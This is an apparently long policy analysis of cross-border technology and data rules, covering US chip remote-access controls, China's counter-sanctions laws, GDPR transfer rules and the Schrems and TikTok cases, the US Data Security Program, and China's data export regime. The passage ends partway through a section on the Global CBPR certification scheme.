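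China had suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 November. Three days before that date, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. American buyers still need ordinary licences, and the suspension never covered the ban on exports to the US military, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes. So China could have retaliated within two weeks of the chip rule by letting the suspension expire, but it did not.

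Relations worsened again within days. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods. On 30 November, it warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China, and the same day China announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots on national security grounds (Martin, in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*). China did not present the robot controls as a response to the chip rule.

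### When obeying one government means disobeying the other

US law can require a company in a third country to turn away a Chinese customer even when Chinese law penalises the company for doing so. Three Chinese instruments are relevant to this conflict, and they work in different ways.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets Chinese people and companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out discriminatory foreign restrictions. The Blocking Rules of January 2021 cover foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries. The Commerce Ministry can prohibit compliance with such a measure, and companies harmed by a breach can claim damages. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added the broader Decree 835, which bars any organisation or individual from carrying out a foreign measure that officials have identified as improper. According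 to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026), China can freeze a foreign offender's assets, ban trade with it or cut off its access to Chinese data.

A hypothetical data centre company in Malaysia has a sales subsidiary in Shanghai and rents 900 H100s, a total of 14.2 million TPP, to a Chinese AI developer under a contract that runs to 2028. That exceeds the American limit of 12 million, so the company needs a BIS licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. If BIS refuses, the company can either keep serving the developer and risk losing its supply of American chips, or end the contract early.

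If it ends the contract, the developer could sue under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law without waiting for a government order. China's Commerce Ministry warned in May 2025 that companies applying US restrictions on Huawei's chips might break this law (Okun and Viterale, *Snap Insight*). Citing the US rule might not help in court, because a Chinese court held in 2026 that complying with a foreign restriction is no defence to breach of contract, and the Supreme People's Court published the case as a model (Casares-Lauritsen, *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives*).

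The Shanghai subsidiary is the weak point, because it gives a Chinese court something to seize. An order under the Blocking Rules would also bind it directly, since such orders cover foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries (Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026)). A Malaysian company with no staff or property in China would mainly risk being put on a Chinese blacklist.

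Casares-Lauritsen finds that liability also grows when a company does more than foreign law clearly requires. Suppose the data centre has a second, unrelated Chinese customer that rents 300 H100s, or 4.7 million TPP. Law firms disagree on whether the American limit applies to each customer separately. If it does, the company may keep the second customer without a licence, and dropping that customer out of caution would be hard to defend in Shanghai. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted by Okun and Viterale, summarises Washington's message as no Chinese customers at all. A company that follows that advice takes on the most legal risk in China.

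Each way out of the conflict depends on an official decision. A BIS licence would remove it. The Shanghai subsidiary could also ask the Commerce Ministry for an exemption under the Blocking Rules, and the ministry should normally answer within 30 days (Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026)). Decree 835 offers exemptions only to Chinese citizens and organisations, so the Malaysian parent could not apply for one.

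It is uncertain how hard China would press such a case. China issued its first order under the Blocking Rules in May 2026, against US sanctions on five oil refineries, and it has used Decree 835 to stop cooperation with EU investigations. By early December it had announced no order against the remote-access rule. Lawsuits pending in Chinese courts include claims of about $40 million against the Chinese subsidiaries of two US banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). An order on chips could backfire, since a data centre forced to choose between Nvidia's chips and its Chinese customers would probably keep the chips.

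### Restraint or substitution

On one reading, mutual dependence restrains both governments. In 2025 China's mineral controls helped push Washington to back down in the trade war, and in November 2026 Beijing continued to allow mineral exports despite its threat. In the syndicated report carried by NDTV, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argued that reimposing rare-earth controls would destroy the truce and that China needs to stop further export controls. Chinese companies still badly want American hardware. The price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in a year, and CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow.

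Dependence has done more to restrain retaliation than to prevent new controls. Washington announced the remote-access rule three days before a summit, even though China's control of the gallium supply was as strong as ever.

The other reading is that each new control speeds up the search for substitutes. Investors seemed to think so on 17 November, when shares in the Chinese AI developer Z.AI fell by 6.8% while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%. Beijing's import policy is stronger evidence, because it means giving up computing power. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If the reports from Hong Kong are right, Beijing has been holding back three times that number of H200s, which are better for training than any Chinese chip. Huawei's output has probably grown a good deal since. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that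 the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, though a plan is weaker evidence than a production count.

The United States is slower to find substitutes. Trump has promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on any single mineral supplier, but in November 2025 Tom's Hardware expected no new Western source of these metals to reach large-scale production within a year. China is also trying to slow the process. Under two other 2026 decrees, companies that move supply chains away from China or look for other sources of critical minerals could face penalties, according to the US government fact sheet in Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026).

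The two readings are compatible if each side's dependence on the other limits what it risks now, while it invests in substitutes. In that case the truce gives both sides time to develop those substitutes, and it will weaken as either side needs the other less. The truce expires on 10 January, five weeks before existing data centres must have their American licences, so Beijing may have to decide whether to renew it without knowing how many Chinese customers BIS will let those data centres keep.

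## How personal data leaves the European Union

A company that wants to send personal data out of the European Union usually does not have to ask for permission first, unlike a seller of AI chips, which applies to BIS before shipping. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company decides for itself whether the transfer is lawful, and it may have to defend that decision to a regulator years later.

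### The exporter's decision

Suppose an insurer in Lisbon wants an outside company to summarise customers' claim letters with an AI model. The insurer must work out whether the letters contain personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Deleting the names is rarely enough to make a letter anonymous, because a date, a street and a description of a car crash can identify the driver. If the insurer replaces the names with codes, the letters are still personal data for the insurer because it holds the key. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone, but few claim letters are anonymous enough to qualify.

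The insurer also needs to know whether a transfer is taking place, a term the GDPR does not define. The European Data Protection Board's guidance sets three conditions: the GDPR applies to the exporter, the exporter sends the data or makes it available to a separate organisation, and that organisation is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Companies in the same corporate group can count as separate. If an AI company in Dublin does all the work there, no transfer takes place. If its sister company in India can open the letters to fix errors, the Dublin company is making a transfer, and the insurer must make sure the transfer is lawful.

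Personal data is easiest to transfer to a country with an adequacy decision, such as Japan or Brazil, because no further safeguard is needed. For the United States, the decision covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework, so a company sending data there has to check that its American supplier is on the Commerce Department's list.

India has no adequacy decision, so a transfer there needs a safeguard. Most companies use standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data, report government demands for it and challenge those that appear unlawful. A multinational group can instead ask regulators to approve binding corporate rules for transfers between its own companies. Under the GDPR, approved codes of conduct and certification can also serve as safeguards.

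Some transfers need neither an adequacy decision nor a safeguard. For example, a travel agency can send a guest's name to a hotel in Bali because the hotel cannot honour the booking without it. Regulators interpret these exceptions narrowly, so an insurer could not rely on them to outsource routine paperwork.

### Essentially equivalent protection

A contract between the exporter and the recipient does not bind a foreign government. If Indian law let officials demand the transferred data without limits, for example, the recipient's promises would not stop them. The exporter therefore has to check whether local law defeats the contract's protections and record the assessment in a document called a transfer impact assessment.

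In 2015, the Court of Justice set the standard of "essentially equivalent" protection. The destination country's law and practice must protect people about as well as EU law does, but the country does not have to copy the GDPR. The European Commission applies this test to a whole country when it considers an adequacy decision. A company using standard contractual clauses applies it to one transfer, though the company may have far less legal expertise than the Commission.

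Most of the assessment concerns government access to the data. The company works out which laws apply to the recipient and how officials use them in practice. The European Data Protection Board looks for clear legal rules, limits that keep access necessary and proportionate, independent oversight and effective remedies. If the laws fall short, the company can add technical protection. Encryption works well when the recipient only stores the data and the keys stay in Europe, because anyone who seizes the server can't read the data.

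It works much less well when the recipient has to read the data. The board's 2021 recommendations give two examples for which it could not envisage an effective technical measure if the local government's powers went too far: a cloud company processing readable data, and staff abroad viewing data remotely for business purposes. An AI model generally has to process the text of a letter to summarise it, so the insurer would probably be in the same position. If nothing closes the gap in protection, the insurer must not send the letters.

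### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The Commission has issued adequacy decisions for three successive EU–US arrangements since 2000. The Court of Justice annulled the first two after complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer who founded the privacy group noyb. It did so because of US surveillance laws and the lack of judicial remedies, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*.

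Safe Harbor, the first arrangement, let American companies certify that they followed a set of privacy principles. Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers after Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. In October 2015 the Court found that the Commission had not established that US law protected data adequately. It also held that laws giving authorities general access to the content of communications violate the essence of the right to privacy.

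Its replacement, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. In July 2020 the Court struck down Privacy Shield with no grace period. It held that American surveillance programmes still went beyond what was strictly necessary. It also found that the ombudsperson was not independent enough of the government and could not issue binding orders to intelligence agencies.

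The Court kept standard contractual clauses valid but required exporters to check the recipient's local law. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for continuing to send data to the United States under the clauses, which had not fixed the problems the Court had identified. By then American surveillance law had undermined both the adequacy decision and the clauses, which were the main alternative to it.

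### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

The 2023 Data Privacy Framework has separate protections against misuse by companies and surveillance by the government. American companies publicly promise to follow its principles. Breaking that promise is a deceptive practice, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish.

The protection against surveillance comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. It limits intelligence gathering to what is necessary and proportionate, and gives Europeans a way to complain. An intelligence official examines each complaint, and the complainant can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, a body inside the Justice Department. The court can order an agency to delete data, but it never tells complainants whether an agency was watching them.

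noyb calls the framework largely a copy of the annulled arrangements. That is too harsh on the surveillance safeguards, since the review court can bind intelligence agencies and the ombudsperson could not.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision. Duball reports that he argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected his case in September 2025. It noted that the US Attorney General could dismiss the review court's judges only for cause, and held that EU law did not require prior authorisation for bulk collection as long as a court could review it afterwards.

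The General Court judged US data protection as it stood when the Commission adopted its decision in 2023, according to a Swedish analysis on Mondaq. Another law firm, writing on Mondaq, expects the Court of Justice to rule on Latombe's appeal in the first half of 2027.

### Trump v. Slaughter

President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025 because he considered her service inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Federal law allowed a President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the US Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision. It held that the FTC exercises executive power, so the President must be able to remove its commissioners at will.

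The European Commission's 2023 decision quoted the old limit on the President's power to remove FTC commissioners when it described the FTC as independent. The FTC keeps all its powers over companies, but a commissioner who acts against a company now has no legal protection from removal if the President objects.

noyb responded the next day in a letter to the Commission, noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026). The EU's treaty law requires independent authorities to supervise data protection, and the 2023 decision refers to the FTC more than 250 times. The letter argues that no other American body has broad enough powers to replace it. noyb sees a constitutional conflict that will outlast the present administration, because the EU can change its treaties only by unanimous vote and the US Constitution now forbids agencies of the kind those treaties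 require. It asked the Commission to repeal the decision with a transition period, and said that it also planned to go to court.

The letter extends the argument to the Data Protection Review Court. In it, noyb reasons that if Congress cannot make an executive body independent, a President cannot do so by an order that any successor can revoke. *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, by the American scholars Propp and Swire, rejects this conclusion. One reason to doubt noyb's conclusion is that the Supreme Court struck down a limit that Congress had imposed on the President, whereas the executive branch set the rules that protect the review court's judges. A President could revoke those rules, but that was already true in 2023, and the General Court still accepted them.

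The European Data Protection Board was more cautious and asked for a review. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, its chair, Talus (2026), called independent supervision "one of the key elements" in judging adequacy but did not ask the Commission to suspend the framework.

Duball reports that the officials who expect no practical effect gave their reasons at a privacy conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, said FTC commissioners "remain fully able and obligated" to enforce the law. He added that few complaints reach the FTC, because companies must first respond to them and then face independent dispute resolution and binding arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said its assessment was continuing, but that the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side and did not affect other transfer tools.

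Greenstein's reply shows that the FTC can still act, but noyb is concerned that a President could now stop it from doing so. The earlier stages of a complaint do not remove that risk, because the FTC is still the authority that can punish a company for ignoring them.

The outcome may depend on how strictly EU judges apply the requirement of independence. In a 2010 case against Germany, the Court of Justice ruled that even a risk of political influence over data protection authorities was unacceptable. The FTC could not meet that standard now. But that case concerned authorities inside the EU. When the Commission assesses another country, the GDPR lists independent supervision as one of the factors it must consider. If the judges look mainly at whether Americans enforce the rules in practice, the officials have a better case.

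The Latombe appeal may not settle this, because the judgment under appeal assessed American protection as it stood in 2023. A new case referred to the Court of Justice by a national court would suit noyb's argument better, because the Court said in such a case in 2015 that judges must also consider events after the adequacy decision. Schrems had not filed his challenge by mid-November, and according to the analysis on Mondaq, any case started in 2026 would reach the Court only in 2029 or 2030.

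### If the Court annuls the framework

The Commission can also suspend, amend or repeal its own decision, but repeal is unlikely, according to the same analysis. If the Court annuls the decision, the consequences will depend on the Court's reasons.

| Legal basis for sending data to the US | If the FTC's lack of independence is the reason | If surveillance or weak remedies are the reason |
|---|---|---|
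| Data Privacy Framework | Ends | Ends |
| Standard contractual clauses and binding corporate rules | Remain usable | Remain valid, but many transfers may fail the impact assessment |
| Exceptions for necessary transfers | Remain usable | Remain usable |

Many companies already have a fallback because they sign standard contractual clauses with American suppliers that belong to the framework. The clauses should still work if the Court objected only to the FTC, because they give European regulators and courts a role in enforcement. They would be a much weaker fallback if the Court rejected the Data Protection Review Court. Companies using the clauses rely on the same executive order and review court in their impact assessments, so they could be ordered to suspend their transfers, as Meta was in 2023.

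Sweden's data protection authority has advised organisations to prepare for annulment, according to Mondaq.

### TikTok's engineers in China

Ireland supervises TikTok for the whole EU because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. In September 2021 the Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into TikTok's data transfers to China. TikTok stored European users' data in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia, but China-based staff of its parent group, ByteDance, could view some of it remotely. They used it for data analysis, customer support and product development, according to Mondaq.

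China has no adequacy decision, so TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses. TikTok acknowledged in its own assessments that Chinese law differed from EU standards. However, it argued that Chinese authorities had no legal basis to compel access to data stored outside China.

The Data Protection Commission rejected that argument in its decision *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025). It found that TikTok had failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate essentially equivalent protection, and that the company's 2021 privacy policy had not told users about the transfers to China. It fined TikTok €530 million, with €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for the privacy policy, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*. It also ordered the company to comply within six months or suspend the transfers.

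TikTok admitted late in the inquiry that it had stored some European data on servers in China, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*. The fine concerned the remote access, which TikTok did not dispute.

#### The fight over the suspension

TikTok appealed and asked the Irish High Court to pause the order in the meantime. It put its losses from the order at $3 billion, according to *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (The Irish Times, 2026). In November 2025 the judge, Rory Mulcahy, granted the pause. He gave considerable weight to the rights of TikTok's 159 million European users but considered the risk to them limited and temporary, whereas TikTok's losses would be almost impossible to quantify. Ireland's Supreme Court left the pause in place on 30 April 2026, RTÉ reported.

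#### The judgment of 3 June 2026

The High Court upheld both findings against TikTok. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the company claimed it only had to satisfy itself that the data had adequate protection. The court replied that a duty to assess must mean a duty to assess adequately. A regulator may therefore examine the company's reasoning, and a gap in it can be enough to prove a violation. The regulator does not have to study Chinese law itself.

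This leaves the burden of proof with the exporter, which chose the recipient and knows how the system works. TikTok broke the law because it had not shown that the data was safe, so the court did not have to find that Chinese officials had obtained, or could lawfully demand, any European user's data.

The court also held that a privacy policy must name the countries outside the EU that data goes to. TikTok said this would make policies too long, but its own December 2022 policy had named them in plain language.

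TikTok had more success challenging the suspension. The court found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law. It also found that the regulator had given no reasons for concluding that Project Clover, TikTok's programme of extra protection for European data, did not justify a milder order. The court cancelled the orders and told the regulator to decide again what TikTok should have to do. The regulator was reconsidering the suspension by the end of June, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

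The dispute over the €530 million fine continues, although many reports said that the judgment had also upheld it. The High Court gave a separate judgment on 30 June, and on 29 July it referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the Court of Justice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. Fines in Ireland are not payable until a court confirms them. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million. A suspension order could therefore have mattered more to TikTok than the fine.

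### When viewing data is a transfer

TikTok's case shows that a company can transfer data without moving the stored copy. According to Mondaq's *Irish High Court TikTok Ruling 2026*, the engineers in China worked with readable data on devices there. Chinese authorities have power over those devices and the people using them, even if the server is in Singapore. Privacy podcast host Bateman notes that holding data only briefly in the memory of an engineer's laptop can count as a transfer. American chip rules now also cover some remote access, but they regulate the use of a machine, while EU law regulates the disclosure of information.

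Viewing personal data from outside the EU does not always count as a transfer. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance, an employee who opens company files on a business trip to India does not transfer them, because the data stays within the same organisation. Storing data with an American cloud company's European subsidiary is not a transfer either if nobody outside Europe can view it, but the customer still has to consider whether US authorities could make the parent company hand the data over.

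A company that wants to avoid transfers must therefore control both where its data is stored and who can see it. The insurer in Lisbon could choose an AI service that runs entirely in Frankfurt and still cause a transfer if the supplier's sister company in India can read customers' letters in the error logs. The supplier could prevent this by having European staff handle the logs, or by removing everything that could identify a customer before anyone in India sees the logs.

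## National security limits on data in the United States and China

National security is a central aim of American and Chinese limits on data exports, whereas the EU limits exports to protect individuals. The American programme targets six foreign governments and the companies and people connected to them. China's rules apply to every destination, and its internet regulator reviews the largest and most sensitive transfers in advance.

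### The US Data Security Program

The Justice Department's Data Security Program took effect in April 2025, under an executive order that President Biden signed in February 2024. The department's *Data Security* describes the programme as "effectively export controls". It says a foreign adversary could use Americans' data for espionage, surveillance and the development of AI, among other purposes.

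The text of the regulation, eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It limits the access of their governments and of "covered persons", who fall into four groups:

- companies organised or mainly based in one of the six countries
- other foreign companies in which covered persons or those governments together hold at least 50%
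- foreigners who live mainly in one of the six countries, or who work for one of those governments or companies
- anyone else the Attorney General designates.

The rule classifies people more by residence than by nationality. A Chinese citizen living in Boston counts as a US person, while one living in Berlin is a covered person only if their employer is covered or the Attorney General designates them. A Chinese company's American subsidiary is also a US person. The subsidiary can hold Americans' data, but the rule applies when it gives its parent access to that data.

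Most of the rule concerns "bulk" data. Data becomes bulk when the amount involved in dealings between the same two parties over 12 months passes a threshold:

| Data about Americans | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as large-scale protein analyses | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | More than 1,000 people |
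| Location to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | More than 100,000 people |

If a data set combines several categories, the lowest threshold applies. There is no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for personal data that a seller markets as belonging to government staff. The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data. By contrast, Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026) point out in *Act before the notice arrives* that many state privacy laws do not cover data stripped of identifying details.

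The rule prohibits some deals and restricts others. A US company may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person. It also may not hire a covered person, buy their services or accept their investment if doing so gives them access to bulk genomic or related biological data. For other kinds of bulk data, these three arrangements are "restricted transactions", which are allowed if the company meets federal security requirements, runs a compliance programme, commissions an independent audit every year and keeps records for ten years. The Justice Department can also license a deal that the rule would otherwise block.

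Several ordinary activities are exempt, including payments, phone roaming, payroll within a corporate group and clinical trials that the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

The rule can also apply to an AI model trained on the data. In one of the rule's examples, a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells access to customers worldwide, including its parent. If the subsidiary ought to know that the chatbot can reproduce the training data, selling the parent a subscription is a prohibited sale of data.

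Companies in friendly countries face fewer limits. An American company that sells bulk data to a European company must make the buyer promise not to resell the data to a covered person. It needs no such promise when it buys cloud storage from a European company. The cloud company's database staff may even live in China, as long as the American customer did not arrange this to evade the regulation.

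### China's three routes

China's rules concern personal information and "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm the country. Companies used to have to guess which data counted as important. Since March 2024, they have needed an assessment for important data only if the authorities have told them their data is important or published a description that covers it, according to the provisions Hao translated.

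A company can send data abroad by one of three routes. In a security assessment, the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews the transfer before it happens. JD Supra's *China Officially Promulgates New Cross-Border Data Transfer Requirements* lists what officials consider, including the risk to national security, the sensitivity of the data and the recipient's obligations. The second route is a standard contract with the foreign recipient, which the company files with the regulator. The third is certification by an approved body. The choice depends on how many people's data the company has sent abroad since 1 January:

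| Data sent abroad | Route |
|---|---|
| Important data, any amount | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information, under 100,000 people | None |
| Ordinary personal information, 100,000 to under 1 million | Contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information, 1 million or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information, under 10,000 people | Contract or certification |
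| Sensitive personal information, 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, normally need an assessment before sending any personal information abroad. Some transfers are exempt from all three routes, however many people's data they include. For example, a travel agency can send passengers' details to a foreign airline, and a multinational can send staff records abroad if it needs to do so to manage its workforce.

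These thresholds are looser than the earlier ones. Under the 2022 measures, a company needed an assessment once it had exported ordinary information on 100,000 people since January of the previous year. The limit is now ten times as high, and the count restarts every January. Approvals now last three years instead of two.

Free-trade zones can loosen the rules further by publishing a "negative list" of data that still needs one of the three routes. Companies in the zone can export all other data without using any of the three. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* lets retailers and hotels export ordinary details of up to 10 million loyalty-scheme members before they need an assessment. Its chapter on AI training data raises the assessment threshold from 10,000 people to 100,000 for text containing sensitive information, and to 50,000 for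 images and audio.

Changes in 2026 have mostly clarified the system. In July the regulator answered three common questions from companies. MLex's *China clarifies cross-border data rules in push for regulatory certainty* (2026) interprets this as a shift from building the rules to making them predictable. Supervision inside China has also become more detailed. Companies that handle important data already had to assess their security risks every year, and measures in force since 20 August regulate how they do it, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026).

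### One health project in both directions

A hypothetical Boston company has health records on 50,000 American patients and wants to hire engineers in Shenzhen to train a diagnostic model on them. The number of patients exceeds the threshold of 10,000, and the engineers are covered persons because they live in China. Hiring them would therefore be a restricted transaction. It would still be restricted if the company employed them through its Chinese subsidiary, because the exemption for corporate groups covers administration and not research.

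The company would have to follow the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions*. These call for measures such as masking and encryption that together stop covered persons from seeing data they could link to an individual. The engineers in Shenzhen could write code for colleagues in Boston to run on the real records, or work with thoroughly masked records, but they could not read the originals. If the records included genetic test results for more than 100 patients, the company would need a licence or an exemption to give the engineers any access.

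A Shanghai company with records on 50,000 Chinese patients might want engineers in Boston to do the same work. Chinese law treats health information as sensitive and counts letting someone abroad view it as an export. The company needs a security assessment because the records cover more than 10,000 people, and it must normally get each patient's separate consent. If the regulator approves, the engineers can read the original records, which the American rule would not allow in the other direction.

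An AI company in Beijing's free-trade zone could use a contract or certification to send text medical records on 50,000 people abroad. It would need a security assessment to send X-rays of that many people, because the threshold for images is 50,000. Beijing's lists for drug and medical device makers could also affect a larger project, since they classify treatment records on 100,000 or more people as important data.

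Moving the engineers to Toronto would take the Boston company's project outside the American restrictions, provided that neither the engineers nor their employer were covered persons, but the Shanghai company would still need its assessment.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A deal that gives a covered person access | An export to any foreign recipient |
| Threshold for health data | More than 10,000 people in 12 months, counted for each recipient | Assessment from 10,000 people since 1 January, contract or certification below that |
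| Ownership test | 50% or more in covered hands | None |
| Anonymised data | Covered | No longer personal information, but may be important data |
| Maximum civil or administrative fine | $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, for serious breaches of personal information law |

The ownership test in the American data rule differs from the headquarters test for chips. A Singapore-based company owned by two Shanghai residents would be a covered person under the data rule, but its headquarters would not make it a restricted buyer of chips.

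The fines can differ greatly for the same project. If each company had annual turnover of $500 million and paid its engineers $1 million, the maximum American civil fine for a violation would be $2 million, while a Chinese fine of 5% of turnover would be $25 million. American law is harsher on individuals who break the rule wilfully, since they can go to prison for up to 20 years. China's Data Security Law separately allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for unlawful exports of important data.

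### Security and harmless exchange

The American security case rests on how easily a foreign government can buy data. In *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026), a former official who helped run the programme describes an experiment in which Duke University researchers posed as international buyers and approached American data brokers. They obtained records on nearly 30,000 members of the armed forces, including home addresses and health conditions, for 12 to 32 cents each. In April 2026, US Central Command confirmed reports that adversaries were using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf.

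Licata argues that privacy law cannot deal with this danger. It gives individuals choices about their own records, but an intelligence service gains most from combining records on thousands of people. Removing names does not solve the problem either, because a phone that travels daily between a base and a house reveals where a soldier lives.

This evidence strongly supports the ban on selling data. It is weaker support for the limits on hiring, because neither case involved a foreign employee or supplier. The ban also does not cover sales between two American companies, so an adversary could buy the data through an American front company. That would be illegal evasion, but hard to detect.

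Critics object that the categories are too broad. National Law Review calls the definitions of sensitive data much broader than those in state privacy laws, though it notes that the thresholds may exempt companies that incidentally transfer small amounts of data. "Health data" includes height, weight and exercise logs. A fitness app that gave a developer in Chengdu access to anonymised workout records from 10,001 Americans would therefore face the same compliance duties as the Boston company.

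Yet the regulation allows an American scientist to share bulk genomic data with a co-author in China if no payment or other benefit is involved. This protects academic work, but it also permits transfers of the type of data with the lowest threshold for restriction. The rule's coverage depends on commercial relationships, which only roughly indicate how dangerous a transfer is.

China's list of important data includes car-camera images of the streets around military sites, much as the American rule protects location data from government sites. But the list also includes AI source code and other "high-value" data related to industrial competitiveness. Those entries protect Chinese companies from foreign competitors, and the national security argument for them is weaker.

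The older categories caused particular problems for carmakers. The law firm Han Kun explains that some categories depended only on the type of data, regardless of its use or amount, so companies struggled to export data that had little to do with national security, even for legitimate business reasons. In January 2026, eight government bodies issued guidelines that tied the categories more closely to particular uses and added exemptions, which suggests that officials accepted much of this criticism.

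### Enforcement so far

The Justice Department gave companies until July 2025 before it made civil enforcement a priority. Anderson and colleagues describe enforcement as "active", but the cases they discuss are private lawsuits. Licata wrote in August 2026 that the programme had "largely remained inert" since April 2025 and that its first civil enforcement actions were still to come. The department had estimated that the programme would cost about $15 million a year to run, but the administration requested no money for it for 2027.

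Licata reports that 33 data brokers told California they had sold or shared data in 2025 with "foreign actors" linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. These deals could be investigated, though some may have been lawful because they happened before April or involved too little data.

Private plaintiffs have moved faster, although the rule gives them no right to sue. They rely on an older federal wiretapping law, under which a company can usually intercept a communication if one party consents. Consent is not a defence if the company's purpose was to commit a crime or other legal wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending the data to companies linked to China meets that test. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois allowed one such case to proceed against the advertising company Index Exchange.

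China's assessments let its regulator stop a transfer before any harm occurs. By March 2025 the regulator had reviewed 44 applications involving important data and rejected seven. Authorities also punish companies that skip the process. In September 2025 Chinese police announced a penalty against Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' information to France without using any of the three routes.

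### The American shift on free data flows

American governments long promoted the free movement of data across borders, including in the 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Deloitte's *Regulations on Promoting and Regulating the Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) contrasts that position with Biden's executive order. The programme under the order makes some data exports depend on who receives them, even if the people described in the data have agreed. Companies in allied countries must also accept limits on resale when they buy Americans' data in bulk.

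The departure is narrower than China's system of control. The United States does not require companies to store data in the country, and an American hospital can still send records to a Canadian laboratory without the Justice Department's approval. The programme is also easier to undo, because a later President could revoke the executive order behind it. Licata therefore wants Congress to write it into law.

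## Certification schemes and trade clauses that connect data regimes

Governments with different data laws can still let personal data pass between them by recognising each other's laws, accepting a certificate that a company has earned, publishing compatible contract terms, or promising in a trade treaty not to block transfers. How much work this saves a company depends largely on whether the exporting country's government also wants to know what officials in the destination country can do with the data, since neither a certificate nor a contract can establish that.

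### Mutual adequacy

In January 2019 the European Commission adopted its adequacy decision for Japan, and Japan's data protection regulator made a matching finding about the EU. A hospital in Osaka and a hospital in Lyon can therefore exchange patient records without standard contractual clauses, though each must still follow its own country's privacy law.

To get this result, Japan kept its statute and its regulator issued binding "supplementary rules" that apply only to data from the EU. For example, Japanese law gave no special protection to data about sexual orientation or trade union membership, so the rules added it for Europeans. They also limit where a Japanese company can send European data next. Because the two laws remain different, Japanese companies need to know which of their records came from Europe.

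Britain began with a copy of the GDPR and has since amended it. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its recognition of British data protection law until 27 December 2031, and Britain recognises the EU in return. Britain now tests whether other countries' protection is "materially lower" than its own, which sounds looser than the EU's test of essential equivalence. If Britain approved a country that the EU would reject, European data could reach that country through Britain. The Commission has some leverage over this because it can decline to renew its recognition when it expires.

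### Certification under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) scheme assesses companies, so governments do not have to judge each other's laws. It grew out of an older scheme of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. The founding text, the *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Declaration* (National Privacy Commission, Philippines), gives the scheme's purpose as promoting interoperability and helping to "bridge different regulatory approaches".

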